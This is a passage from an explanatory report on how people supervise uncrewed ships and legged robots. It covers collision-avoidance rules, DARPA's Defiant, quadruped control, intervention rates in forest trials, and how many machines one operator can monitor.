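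(3 × 9 + 4 × 12) ÷ (9² + 12²) = 75 ÷ 225 = 1/3 hour

In 20 minutes the other vessel will have moved 3 miles west and 4 miles south relative to the USV, so the distance between them will be zero. A sailor with a compass could see the danger without this calculation, because the other vessel stays on a bearing of about 37 degrees as it approaches. Under Rule 7, there is a risk of collision when an approaching vessel's bearing hardly changes.

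The other vessel is on the USV's starboard side, so the USV must give way. If it slows to 6 knots at once, v becomes (−9, −6) and the time to CPA becomes 51 ÷ 117 hours, or about 26 minutes. The vessels will then be about 1.7 miles apart, and the other vessel will already have crossed ahead of the USV. The next table compares some alternatives, assuming for simplicity that the USV can change course or speed instantly.

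| What the USV does | Distance at CPA, nautical miles |
|---|---|
| Keeps going at 12 knots | 0 |
| Slows to 11 knots at once | 0.2 |
| Slows to 6 knots after ten minutes | 0.8 |
| Turns 30 degrees to starboard at once, still at 12 knots | 1.6 |
| Slows to 6 knots at once | 1.7 |

Waiting ten minutes halves the clearance, because by then the vessels have covered half the distance between them. If the USV's sensors measure the other vessel's speed as 9 knots when it is actually 8.25, the small change of slowing to 11 knots puts the two on an exact collision course.

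The rules favour an obvious change partly because the other ship's crew may also act. Suppose the USV slows to 6 knots, but the officer on the other vessel does not notice and cautiously halves speed to 4.5 knots. The two are again on course to collide, now in 40 minutes. Rule 8 therefore calls for a change that another vessel's crew can readily see by eye or on radar, and discourages a series of small ones. Under the same rule, a turn alone may be the most effective action where there is enough room. A turn is usually easier to see than a loss of speed because the ship presents a different side or different lights. In this example the 30-degree turn may be the better choice, even though it gives slightly less clearance.

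### When several ships meet

The COLREGs assign roles to vessels in pairs, which can produce conflicting duties. If one ship is overtaking a USV while another crosses from starboard, the USV must hold its course for the first and turn to give way to the second. Avoiding a collision comes before either duty, but the rules do not rank the two duties. According to Lercher and colleagues, many existing programs put giving way first. This is a sensible choice, but the developers made it rather than a regulator.

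Like the law, Lercher and colleagues' method puts avoiding collisions first and leaves the other two duties unranked. A manufacturer can add a ranking, or an aim such as taking a shorter route, as long as it does not overturn the law's ranking. Lercher and colleagues prove that such additions can only narrow the set of legally acceptable outcomes.

In one version of the method, each ship lists combinations of paths, called Nash equilibria, in which no ship could do better by its own priorities if it alone changed its path. The ships then exchange lists and adopt the best combination that appears on all of them.

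The tests simulated seven encounters, each involving two to four vessels. Each vessel had a fixed menu of paths, with turns to either side and different speeds. In the overtaking and crossing case, the three vessels had menus of 36, 4 and 90 paths, giving 12,960 combinations. The largest test had 164,934. Lercher and colleagues found that every rule breach in the agreed outcomes happened either because a duty of higher or unranked priority forced it or because no path on the menu would have complied. They also identified defecting vessels from public information in every case they tested.

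An investigator would welcome that sort of explanation after a near miss. But the conditions were easier than in most encounters at sea, because the vessels exchanged proposals and committed to a complete path before the encounter began. Most crews have no equipment for such an exchange and can change their minds at any moment.

In two simulations, Patil and colleagues tested a ship that plans its own course. It travelled at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots) towards a goal 7 kilometres away, with shallow water nearby. In the first simulation it met one ship head-on and kept at least 552 metres away. In the second it met one ship head-on and another crossing from starboard, and kept at least 597 metres away. Each calculation took less than 6 of the 100 milliseconds available.

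This is good evidence that the method is fast enough to run at sea, but two encounters are far too few to show how often it would fail. Patil and colleagues describe the results as safe and compliant with the rules, but 552 metres is only about 0.3 nautical miles, and many officers would probably want more room in open water.

### Running an engine room with no engineers

A ship's engineers do many small jobs, such as changing a clogged filter or tightening a loose fitting before it leaks. On a USV, such faults can worsen until the ship reaches port or stops. Seahawk's builder reworked the ship's machinery for this reason. DARPA went further with its No Manning Required Ship programme (NOMARS), which produced Defiant, a ship with no provision for people aboard at any point at sea.

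Defiant is 55 metres long and needs no passageways, so it can be narrower than a ship that has them. Naval Technology reports a range of 7,000 nautical miles and a top speed of 20 knots, and DARPA designed the ship to operate for up to a year without human intervention. In *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the trials, DARPA says reliability becomes the hardest problem once nobody is aboard to maintain the systems.

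An uncrewed ship can carry spare equipment in case something breaks. Suppose, for illustration, that an engine has a 90 percent chance of lasting a month at sea. With two such engines, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so the ship has a 99 percent chance of keeping at least one running. This calculation assumes that the failures are unrelated. But dirty fuel can stop both engines if they draw on the same tank, so the real chance would be lower than 99 percent.

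According to Naval Technology, the American company Hyliion won a contract in May 2026 to test a new power system with four separate 200-kilowatt generators on Defiant. If one generator failed, the ship would still have three-quarters of its power. DARPA also paid for research into software that monitors a ship's condition and adapts to faults, and into designs that leave maintenance to a depot ashore.

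Such software may have to make choices that a chief engineer would normally make. If an engine starts to overheat while the ship is avoiding a tanker, the choice is between shutting the engine down to protect it and keeping it running to protect the ship. A supervisor should find out beforehand whether a person or the software makes that choice, and whether the navigation software is alerted immediately if the ship loses power.

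DARPA planned to start a months-long demonstration in spring 2025, but Defiant did not reach the Pacific until 4 September. It sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles to Port Hueneme in five days. After about a week of tests there, it covered another 1,000 miles and was in Long Beach by the end of the month. Both ocean passages took place within a single month, far short of a year. Engineers spent the winter making changes to improve the ship's reliability, and in March 2026 it was in final acceptance trials for its perception, navigation and machinery control software.

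### Refuelling without people on the receiving ship

Ships normally refuel at sea with sailors on both vessels handling lines and hoses. Putting sailors on a USV just to refuel it would mean designing it to keep them safe, and transferring them in rough seas can be dangerous. DARPA's *Automated fueling-at-sea test completed for unmanned surface vehicle program* (2024) describes a system that needs people only on the ship supplying the fuel. The two vessels pass a lead-line between them. A refuelling probe then crosses to the USV and connects to a receiving station, and pumping begins.

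In the first refueling test, Mariner supplied Ranger, another of the Navy's experimental ships. Both had people aboard, but those on Ranger only observed. In September 2025, Defiant repeated the procedure with nobody aboard. Both tests used water instead of fuel. They show that the connection works, but a tanker's crew would also want to see how the system handles a fuel leak or a probe that won't release.

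Seahawk has also practised astern refuelling. The Navy released pictures in September 2026 of the ship trailing the destroyer USS Chafee for the exercise, The Maritime Executive reports. Seahawk holds only 14,000 gallons of fuel, which makes refuelling important when it accompanies a carrier.

### The voyages and who vouches for them

Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced on 14 October 2026 that the Theodore Roosevelt carrier strike group had sailed with a large USV, the first such deployment. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), and Naval Today both say the group left San Diego in late September, while The Maritime Executive gives 8 October. Leidos (2026) had announced on 8 September that Seahawk was operating with the group, which may refer to training before the deployment.

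Bloomberg also reported, citing Leidos, that the Roosevelt's personnel operated Seahawk during the RIMPAC exercise. But Leidos's September release names Sea Hunter as the only medium USV in the exercise, so Bloomberg may have confused the two ships.

Leidos is still the main source for what Seahawk can do. Cao confirmed that a USV was there, but not how well it steers. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, told Breaking Defense that the deployment was an important early step in working out how crewed and uncrewed ships can operate together. On that view, the voyage is still partly an experiment, even though Seahawk now belongs to the operational fleet.

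The account of Sea Hunter's passage also comes from a company. Leidos says the ship operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego after RIMPAC. In its release, Leidos does not mention an escort, though the ship had one on its 2019 voyage between the same ports, or state how many times an operator intervened.

The T38 Devil Ray's eight-day mission is the clearest reported case of a boat managing without help nearby. It spent all 192 hours without a chase boat or escort, though Shephard's account comes largely from the boat's maker, MARTAC. The Navy's Point Mugu Sea Range conducted the trial, so the boat may have met less traffic than it would on a busy shipping route. Its two days on one engine are useful evidence that one engine can hold it in position, but the shutdown was planned, and an engine that failed without warning in bad weather would be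 much harder to handle.

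## Moving a legged robot and what its handler still does

Unlike a boat, which stays afloat if its engine fails, a quadruped collapses if its legs lose power. Its software has to keep it upright while moving it, and the handler cannot help with balance. The handler chooses where the robot goes, watches its camera feeds and takes over the steering when it gets stuck.

### How a quadruped stays on its feet

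The Vision 60 has three motors in each of its four legs, according to Philadelphia Magazine's *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2026). Most four-legged robots share this layout, with two motors swinging the leg at the hip and one bending the knee. Sensors measure the angle of every joint, and the current in each motor shows roughly how hard the leg is pushing. Another sensor in the body measures tilt and acceleration. The software uses these measurements to estimate how the body is moving and which feet are on the ground.

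It then has to decide where the next foot should land. A simple rule, which many walking programs build on, gives the distance ahead of the hip:

x = vT ÷ 2 + k(v − v₀)

Here v is the robot's actual speed, v₀ is its intended speed, T is the time a foot stays on the ground, and k is a number the engineers tune. If the robot is walking at the intended 1 metre per second and each foot stays down for 0.3 seconds, the foot should land 15 centimetres ahead of the hip. If a shove from behind speeds the robot up to 1.4 metres per second, and k is 0.1 seconds, the distance becomes 21 + 4 = 25 centimetres. The longer step slows the body, much as a person who stumbles forward throws out a leg.

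The software must also decide how hard each leg pushes. In model-predictive control, it uses a simplified model of the robot's physics to predict how the body will move over the next fraction of a second. It then plans the forces that should bring the body closest to the intended movement without making a foot slip or overloading a motor. It applies only the first step of this plan, then recalculates from new sensor readings.

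The main alternative is a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into joint movements. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The simulated robot earns points for moving as commanded and loses them for falling or wasting energy, and training favours the movements that score well. The simulator also varies the friction, the robot's weight and the shoves it gets, so the policy can cope with real ground. *Robot dog can climb stairs, navigate a forest and bound over logs* (Hughes-Castleberry, 2026) describes a quadruped that learned in this way to adapt to its surroundings using two gaits, or patterns of stepping, that it already had.

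A model-predictive controller has an explicit friction limit that an engineer can look up, but a trained policy does not. Testers therefore have to find the policy's limits by running it on different kinds of ground, and repeat the tests after retraining.

Some walking policies use a map of the ground ahead, while others work only by feel. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) reports trials of both on ANYmal, a 50-kilogram quadruped, in forests in Finland, Britain and Switzerland. The policy that worked by feel did better in dense undergrowth, probably because the robot's sensors could not detect the ground through the leaves.

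### From a destination to a footstep

In the forest trials, the operator marked out an area on a laptop, and the software proposed a route of waypoints going back and forth across it. A second program steered the robot towards each waypoint, using a map of the surrounding 4 by 4 metres divided into 4-centimetre squares. If the robot could not reach a waypoint, the program reported this and the robot tried another. The program sent only the forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn to the policy controlling the legs. The policy converted these into movements of all twelve motors.

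A handler with a joystick typically supplies the same three numbers. The handler could not control the legs directly, because a controller that updates twelve motors fifty times a second issues 600 commands every second. A person also needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a stumble, and the video may arrive late, so the robot has usually recovered or fallen before the handler can act.

The division of control between driver and software matters after an accident. ANYmal tripped and fell in thick undergrowth in Switzerland while someone was driving it by remote control. The researchers considered the area unsuitable for autonomous walking. The driver chose where the robot went, while its software chose each footstep. An investigator who reads only that the robot was "under manual control" could blame the driver for a failure of the walking software, or miss that the driver should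 never have sent it there.

### Patrolling a base

On a security patrol, a person sets the route beforehand and the robot follows it. Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida tried this early. After a demonstration there on 10 November 2020, Price reported in *Computerized canines to join Tyndall AFB* that the sergeant in charge of the base's electronic sensors would set each robot's path and monitor it. Staff in the operations centre would be able to watch a robot's video, drive it using a virtual-reality headset and talk to people through its attached radio. A guard would presumably take over when something on the video needed a closer look or the robot could not get past an obstacle.

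The first robots for Tyndall's security squadron arrived on 22 March 2021, according to Del Valle. They were four prototype Vision 60s, each with 14 sensors, that could work semi-autonomously or under a user's control, according to Waters in *Hanscom teams support testing of A.I. and ‘robotic dogs’ at Tyndall*. Major Jareth Lamb, who worked on the project, said that anyone who had played a video game could learn to use the control pad and joystick with minimal training. That is plausible for steering, but a trained guard still has to decide whether a man beside a fence is an intruder or a worker.

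The Air Force also wanted software on the robots to detect threats. This could spare a guard from watching hours of empty road, but the guard may then look only when the software raises an alert. A supervisor should find out what happens when the software misses someone. Johanna Lewis, the programme manager, warned that people who saw the robots walking around thought they were finished, when they still needed a lot of development and testing.

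Other bases followed. A photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Robot dogs modernize security patrols at Dyess* shows a sergeant testing a robot's durability and strength at Dyess, in Texas, in August 2022. Support Our Troops reports that staff from Asylon, a Pennsylvania company, led a robot in a demonstration for Air Force security forces at MacDill, in Florida, in March 2024.

Asylon runs its software on Spot, a quadruped made by another company, and sells patrols as a service. The robot charges automatically, and people can watch live video and take over the driving remotely, according to Defense Advancement's *USAF to Explore Use of Asylon DroneDog Security Robot System*. Security Systems News reported that when Asylon won a $12 million Air Force contract for base security, its chief executive cited 85,000 successful commercial missions. The company's figure does not show how often a person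 had to rescue the robot.

In July 2026 Asylon said the Air Force had picked it for a further test in Georgia, this time with four of its products working as one network (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The job there is to inspect aircraft rather than guard them. *Georgia air force base adopts robot dogs, drones to inspect airplanes* (Kovac, 2026) describes Spot walking the tarmac at Robins Air Force Base that November as part of a plan to speed up the intake of aircraft for repair. Six years after the Tyndall demonstration, it is still unclear how many American bases routinely rely on robot patrols.

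### Going into a building

In an unfamiliar building, the handler steers most of the time. Philadelphia Magazine reports that the Vision 60 can climb stairs and enter a closed room while people at a safe distance guide it using its video and other sensors. An optional arm can turn a doorknob or hold a camera up to a window. The robot handles each stair by itself, but the handler decides whether it should climb, which door it should try and when it should come back out.

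Two civilian jobs illustrate the work. In August 2025 Pennsylvania State Police drove a Vision 60 around a house where an armed suspect was hiding and rammed the back door with it. The distraction helped officers get in safely, according to Gavin Kenneally, the chief executive of Ghost Robotics. After part of a parking garage under construction in Philadelphia collapsed in April 2026, Ghost sent an engineer with a robot. The robot mapped a level too dangerous for rescuers while they were still trying to locate two trapped workers. A fire battalion chief confirmed that account. An army unit on operations may not have the manufacturer's engineer there to help.

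Concrete walls and basements weaken radio signals, so the handler should know how far the link reaches before sending the robot downstairs. Even in open forest, the researchers using ANYmal found its built-in Wi-Fi too weak to monitor a mission, and they later set up about four relay units around the site.

Bomb disposal starts the same way, with the robot walking up to the object while its handler stays back. Handling the object is a separate job that needs a robotic arm and a person who knows what not to touch. Mine clearance with Spot in Ukraine is the closest wartime example, but Focus.ua does not explain how people controlled the robot. It also reports a Ukrainian soldier's claim, made in spring 2026, that robot dogs had taken part in fighting near Lyman, though no video has confirmed this.

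### Carrying loads

A load carrier is most useful when it needs very little handling, because soldiers on the march have other tasks. Ideally, a person picks the destination or route and the robot travels there without further help. There is no public information on how often soldiers steer the Indian Army's MULE themselves on the mountain paths of Kashmir, or how often they have to help it.

The United States tried the idea earlier with LS3, the Legged Squad Support System. It walked autonomously over hundreds of kilometres of forest and other natural ground, which Mattamala and colleagues call a significant achievement. But its combustion engine was noisy, a serious drawback for a patrol that wants to stay hidden. Electric quadrupeds are much quieter. When a Vision 60 stands still, its cooling fans make only a quiet whir. Placing electric motors in the legs also made it easier for a robot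 to sense the ground and respond to it.

The drawback is a smaller load and a shorter trip. The MULE can carry enough to help one or two soldiers but not a whole squad. ANYmal lasts about 90 minutes on a battery and averaged 0.6 metres per second in the forests. At that pace it could cover a little over 3 kilometres, or about 1.6 kilometres each way, with no charge in reserve. A heavy load would probably shorten that range.

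### How often people have to step in

On each of 16 missions in the forest trials, a safety operator followed ANYmal with a remote control and took over when it was about to hit something or had walked into a dead end. Mattamala and colleagues counted all commands within ten seconds as one intervention. The last column below shows the total distance divided by the number of interventions.

| Place and date | Ground | Distance walked | Interventions | Metres per intervention |
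|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo, Finland, May 2023 | Conifer forest, mostly flat, one boggy area | 1,751 m | 26 | 67 |
| Wytham Woods, UK, October 2023 | Slope with little undergrowth | 215 m | 2 | 108 |
| Forest of Dean, UK, February 2024 | Flat oak plantation in winter | 665 m | 8 | 83 |
| Wytham Woods, UK, June 2024 | Undergrowth about 50 cm tall | 761 m | 23 | 33 |
| Stein am Rhein, Switzerland, July 2024 | Mild slope with less undergrowth | 728 m | 8 | 91 |

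Altogether the robot needed help 67 times in just over 4 kilometres, or about once every two and a half minutes. Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds, and the robot walked by itself for more than 90 percent of the time. It completed three missions without help.

A person who has to be ready to intervene every two or three minutes can't do much else. "Autonomous for 90 percent of the time" is also correct, but it suggests that one person could easily look after several robots. On a one-kilometre supply run, the winter rate from the Forest of Dean would mean about 12 interventions, and the summer rate from Wytham Woods about 30.

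A military unit could face worse conditions than those in the trials. The researchers chose plots that the robot had a reasonable chance of crossing, and in June they avoided one part of Wytham Woods because the undergrowth was about a metre high. Soldiers often have less choice of route. The safety operator was also close enough to see trouble coming, whereas a distant handler would see only what the cameras showed. However, the robot and its software changed between trials, so the undergrowth may not explain the whole difference between winter and summer.

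A prepared route is easier. In *Stop to Decide* (2026), a quadruped completed an inspection-style course with a corridor and stairs in 18 of 20 trials, taking about 77 seconds each time. It failed once when it was late to find its guide line again and once when it drifted off course until the operator stepped in. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from 70 to 97 percent. Even at 90 percent, the robot would complete a patrol ten times as long without a failure only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰), if failures are independent.

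*Harness Robotic OS* (2026) reports a better result from another inspection patrol. Its robot reached every waypoint and ran for more than three hours. It found between 85 and 95 percent of problems such as blocked fire lanes and damaged facilities, depending on the type. But the study also gives an overall miss rate below 5 percent, which conflicts with those figures unless it counted misses differently. An auditor who gets a similar table from a contractor should ask for the raw counts.

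A robot can also have a low intervention rate because it is often idle. In the final field test in *MOSAIC* (2026), which rehearsed a lunar mission with a team of robots, people had to drive the robots unexpectedly for only 8.45 percent of the mission time. But the robots were idle for 52 percent of it, partly because they were waiting or planning between tasks. Spot was out of action for 31.8 percent of the mission after technical trouble at the start. A unit should therefore record downtime as well as takeovers.

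All these figures come from civilian research. Price and Waters give no counts of falls or takeovers at Tyndall, and company totals of miles and missions cannot replace them. A unit can easily record the distance walked, the type of ground, the number of takeovers and the reason for each.

### Where Unitree's designs came from

Unitree sold more than 18,000 quadrupeds in 2025, according to company filings. In August 2026 Martina reported for Reuters that the company had based its most successful robot dogs on research that the US military funded. *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, a longer copy of his report in The Standard, traces how that research led to Unitree's robots.

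Between 2010 and 2020 the US Army paid for a research alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories. In 2016 a University of Pennsylvania group that included Kenneally removed the heavy central gearbox and put the motors in the legs. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then used features of that design in a stronger robot, Mini Cheetah, which it presented in 2019. Ben Katz, who helped develop Mini Cheetah, had described its actuators, the motor units that move its joints, in his master's thesis some months earlier. Within six months he found Chinese companies making copies. He told Reuters that the dimensions of Unitree's Go series were almost identical to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter".

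Kenneally also said that Unitree's first mass-market robot originated in the Army project, but he now runs a competitor. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, gave more convincing evidence in his 2016 thesis, where he cited the MIT work, called it pioneering, and referred to Kenneally's paper.

The researchers published their findings openly, and The Standard says Unitree did nothing underhanded. Joao Ramos, another former MIT researcher, thinks Unitree copied the shape and structure but credits it with the engineering needed for mass production. Unitree says on its website that it developed its motors and controllers independently, and did not respond to Reuters.

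The US Army obtained a waiver in September 2023 to buy two Unitree Go2 legged robots. In June 2026 the Pentagon put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, which limits US forces' future use of its robots.

There is no public account of how the Chinese army controls its quadrupeds, and most of what is known comes from state television. Its broadcasts have shown Go2s alongside troops and, in May 2024, an armed Unitree-based robot on an exercise with Cambodia, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Greek outlet Euro2day. *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of a newer Unitree model with wheels on its legs appeared in joint drills in Mongolia. In another broadcast, a humanoid robot gestured to three quadrupeds behind it that the way ahead was clear. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal cautions that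 the gesture does not mean the humanoid had assessed the situation itself. An operator off camera could have directed the whole scene. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use.

### Falls, flat batteries and trapped fingers

A Vision 60 weighs 105 pounds (48 kilograms) and stands 27 inches (69 centimetres) tall. If it slips on a staircase, it could badly hurt anyone below, so nobody should walk directly behind it. People may also have to fetch a robot that falls or gets stuck, which puts them in the place the robot was supposed to keep them out of. In Finland, ANYmal sank up to its body in a hole in a bog and could not continue. Mattamala and colleagues say that neither cameras nor lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, could have detected such a hole.

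The handler also has to turn the robot around before the battery warning light comes on, so that it has enough charge to return. Advertised running times are a poor guide because cold, hills and cargo can all reduce a battery's range. Unitree claims up to five hours for its B2, but a unit should measure the running time with its own load on its own terrain.

Kovac reports that the Spot at Robins had "Do Not Touch" written on its hind legs. A motor strong enough to lift the robot can trap a finger when the knee folds. A robot that is standing still may also move a leg without warning to keep its balance. Handlers should cut power to the motors before they lift a robot, change its battery or free a leg.

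Glass and water can cause sensor errors. A laser beam may pass through a clean glass door, so the map shows an open doorway. It may also bounce off still water at an angle and not return to the sensor, so a shallow puddle and a deep hole can look alike. The handler can often tell the difference on video and should steer by hand in such places.

People are harder to allow for because they move. The robot in *Harness Robotic OS* responded to obstacles in under 200 milliseconds. The Vision 60 has a top speed of 4.5 miles per hour (2 metres per second), according to Popular Science's *The Air Force's new guard dogs are robots*. At that speed, a robot with a 200-millisecond delay would travel 40 centimetres before it began to respond, so a lower speed limit makes sense on a crowded base.

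A quadruped is a computer with cameras and a radio, so someone who broke into its control link could watch the base or walk the robot into a crowd. Before a commercial model goes on patrol, its owner should know whether the link is encrypted, which outside servers the robot contacts, and who can change its software remotely.

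## Supervising machines from a control station

A patrol robot and its handler usually work on the same base. The people supervising a USV may be ashore, on another ship or in another country, and most of what they know about the vessel reaches them over a data link. How many vessels they can supervise depends on how often the software needs help and how quickly they can give it.

### Who watches, and from where

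In civilian shipping, such a station is usually called a remote operation centre. An operator there may steer one ship, monitor another that steers itself, or instruct a whole fleet, according to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025). One person may do all three during a single watch, so the station needs a clear procedure for taking the helm. Without one, there may be a moment when nobody is sure whether the person or the software is steering.

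Naval control stations can be far from the vessels they supervise. In April 2025 the US 6th Fleet controlled uncrewed craft off Troia, Portugal, from an operations centre in Naples, roughly 2,000 kilometres away (Holloway, 2025, *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center*). A station aboard a nearby ship can use a shorter link. However, each operator and technician who goes to sea needs a bunk and meals, according to Ocean News' *The US Navy Breaks New Ground with USV Autonomy*. For most uncrewed systems, several operators with several joysticks have controlled a single vehicle, according to the same article.

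Task Force 59, the 5th Fleet unit that operates the Corsairs, has its headquarters and a robotics operations centre in Bahrain. It has tested or operated more than 23 types of uncrewed system since 2021, according to Forces News' *How a US Navy sea drone unit rescued Apache crew*. Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026) reports that contractors own and operate most of these systems. The person at the screen may therefore be a company employee. There is no public figure for how many people stand watch in Bahrain or how many boats each one supervises.

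The Navy is also training its own people. In 2024 it created an enlisted job, robotics warfare specialist, for sailors who operate and maintain uncrewed systems. According to Fletcher, it has since set up a career path for officers who work with these systems. An auditor can't tell from either role whether someone has practised taking over a vessel in traffic.

On land, the control station may be a handset operated by a single handler, as it is for CODiAQ. The handler may also be a guard or a soldier with other duties. A handler looking down at a small screen is not watching the street, so in a dangerous place a second person may have to protect them.

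### What the screen shows

A research station at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology illustrates the basic features of a control station. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes its simulator for milliAmpere2, a passenger ferry. The main screen shows the view from a camera on the ferry, overlaid with the speed, heading and number of passengers. From a control pad, the operator can stop the ferry and hold it in position, drop the anchor, switch to manual control, or call the passengers, the harbour authorities and the emergency services. The station also has a joystick for steering and speakers for alarms.

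A naval operator would also need a chart of nearby vessels and their predicted closest points of approach, engine and fuel status, and link quality. The screen should clearly show who or what is in control. A prototype described in *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) puts the camera view first and explicitly displays the control mode. If the control mode weren't displayed, an operator could put down the joystick, mistakenly thinking the autopilot was on.

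In *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch notes that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board. An officer on a ship may feel a change in the engine's vibration or smell smoke before an instrument registers a fault. An operator ashore learns of the problem only if someone has fitted the right sensor and connected it to an alarm.

The alarm settings on naval USVs are not public. Based on how these machines work, an operator should expect a call when:

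- another vessel's predicted closest point of approach falls below a set distance;
- the vessel leaves its planned route or the software cannot find a safe one;
- a sensor fails, or the radar and cameras disagree about a contact;
- an engine overheats, fuel runs low or water gets into the hull;
- the link becomes slow or unreliable, before contact is lost altogether.

For a quadruped, the equivalent alarms would cover falls, blocked paths and a low battery. Someone has to choose each threshold. If a USV sounds an alarm for every fishing boat within two miles, its operator will soon dismiss alarms without reading them. If it sounds one only when a boat is within 300 metres, the operator may have no time to do anything useful.

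### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out is the number of machines that one person can supervise. A common way to estimate it uses the neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine runs safely unattended, the interaction time (IT), which is how long the operator spends helping it, and the waiting time (WT) before that help begins:

Fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

Suppose a USV can run for ten minutes by itself and then needs two minutes of attention. During those ten minutes the operator can help five other vessels for two minutes each, so one operator can supervise six vessels in total.

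| Conditions | NT, minutes | IT, minutes | WT, minutes | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet water, no waiting | 10 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Quiet water, three-minute wait | 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Heavy traffic, no waiting | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A vessel may wait in a queue while the operator deals with other vehicles, or wait while the operator works to understand a new situation. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) distinguish these two kinds of waiting in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*. The formula treats both as if they used up the operator's time. That is right for the second kind but cautious for the queue, because the operator is helping another vessel meanwhile.

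The first row of the table is too optimistic. With six vessels, the operator would be busy every minute of the watch, and each alarm would have to arrive just as the previous one was resolved. If alarms arrive at random and take two minutes on average to handle, with some taking longer than others, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of almost three minutes. With three vessels, the average wait falls to about 45 seconds, which could still be too long if a vessel is about to hit something.

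In simulations of uncrewed aircraft reported in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), including waiting time cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of what was going on. When the aircraft were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, the number still fell by 36 percent. The same cuts would reduce the six vessels above to about two with the 67 percent cut and four with the 36 percent cut.

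Estimates for other machines vary widely because the tasks differ. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search task and found that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight, though they thought this number depended heavily on the task. In *Plan or not* (2014), people working remotely with a search-and-rescue robot had a fan-out of 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not. By the formula that leaves out waiting time, one robot took up about 43 percent of a person's time with planning and 60 percent without. Planning software helped a great deal, but a fan-out of 2.30 is still too low for one person to manage three robots.

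*FleetScape* (2026) measured how long pilots spent on each task in small drone trials. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a loss of GPS took about 38 seconds, including 5 seconds to understand the situation. Replanning a route took about 51 seconds, and relaunching a charged drone took 5 seconds. Each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. Those figures imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones per pilot, but the calculation omits the time drones spend waiting for a pilot. If two collision warnings came at once, the second drone could wait 38 seconds.

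Even when an operator's average workload is low, several machines may need attention at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robot arms learning laboratory and household tasks would occupy between 8.5 and 30.8 percent of one operator's time, but adds that these averages do not limit simultaneous alerts or waiting. A stuck robot arm can usually be left in place until the operator is free, whereas a boat in a current keeps moving while it waits.

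In forest trials, the ANYmal quadruped needed help about every two and a half minutes, usually for less than 20 seconds, which gives a fan-out of around eight. But the safety operator was walking nearby and already knew what the trouble was. If a distant handler needed an extra minute to work out the problem from video, the fan-out would drop to about three, and help would come too late for a robot about to walk into a ditch.

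### The Navy's claim for Leviathan

Leviathan is a US Navy software package for small USVs that combines navigation, a common control system and automatic target recognition. The Navy says it provides "the ability for a single operator to manage multiple unmanned vessels" from stations ashore or on ships. Defence Blog's *US Navy tests drone boat swarm* reports that the Navy demonstrated it on eight prototype boats with minimal human input. Navy operators had already used its navigation software on small USVs in a 2024 exercise in San Diego, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2024), which helped develop the software.

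For one person to supervise eight boats, the time each boat can run safely unattended (NT) must be at least seven times the sum of the time the operator spends helping it (IT) and the time it waits for help (WT). If each boat needs two minutes of help at a time and never waits, it must run safely for 14 minutes in between. With a three-minute wait, it must run for 35 minutes. If traffic is heavy enough that each boat needs attention every two minutes, the operator would have to deal with each one in about 17 seconds.

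Fourteen minutes is plausible in open water, because larger USVs have sailed for more than a day on a single command. But Defence Blog does not report how many operators took part in the demonstration, how long it lasted, how much traffic the boats met or how often anyone intervened. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that Leviathan can run eight boats at once, but not the claim that one person could have supervised all eight safely.

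The Navy makes a similar claim for Vesuvius Spiral 2, the system that linked Naples with Portugal. One of its engineers told Holloway that one operator could command aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles together, without more staff. The basic formula leaves out the effect of mixing types, which probably makes the job harder because the operator has to recall a different set of controls and dangers at each switch.

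A buyer can test such claims by asking for the control station's log from the busiest hour of a trial, since an average over several quiet days at sea would obscure how operators performed during that hour. The log should include how many boats each operator had, when each alarm sounded, and how long it took someone to respond.

### What happens to people who mostly watch

*fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing* reviews research on control rooms and finds that operators are more likely to make errors when they have too much or too little to do. An overloaded operator may fix on one problem and miss the rest, while an underloaded one gets bored, drowsy or inattentive. Supervising USVs can involve both conditions, since two alarms may sound at once after hours of empty sea.

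The most useful experiment on remote ship operators comes from Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*. They put 32 people in a simulator. Some were trained navigators and others were video gamers. Each participant dealt with two emergencies. In one, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the other, the participant had to notice the problem and take over. The researchers varied five conditions:

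| Condition | Settings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamers or navigators | Both had useful skills; neither group did better overall |
| Quiet monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Vessels supervised | 1 or 3 | Worse performance with 3 |
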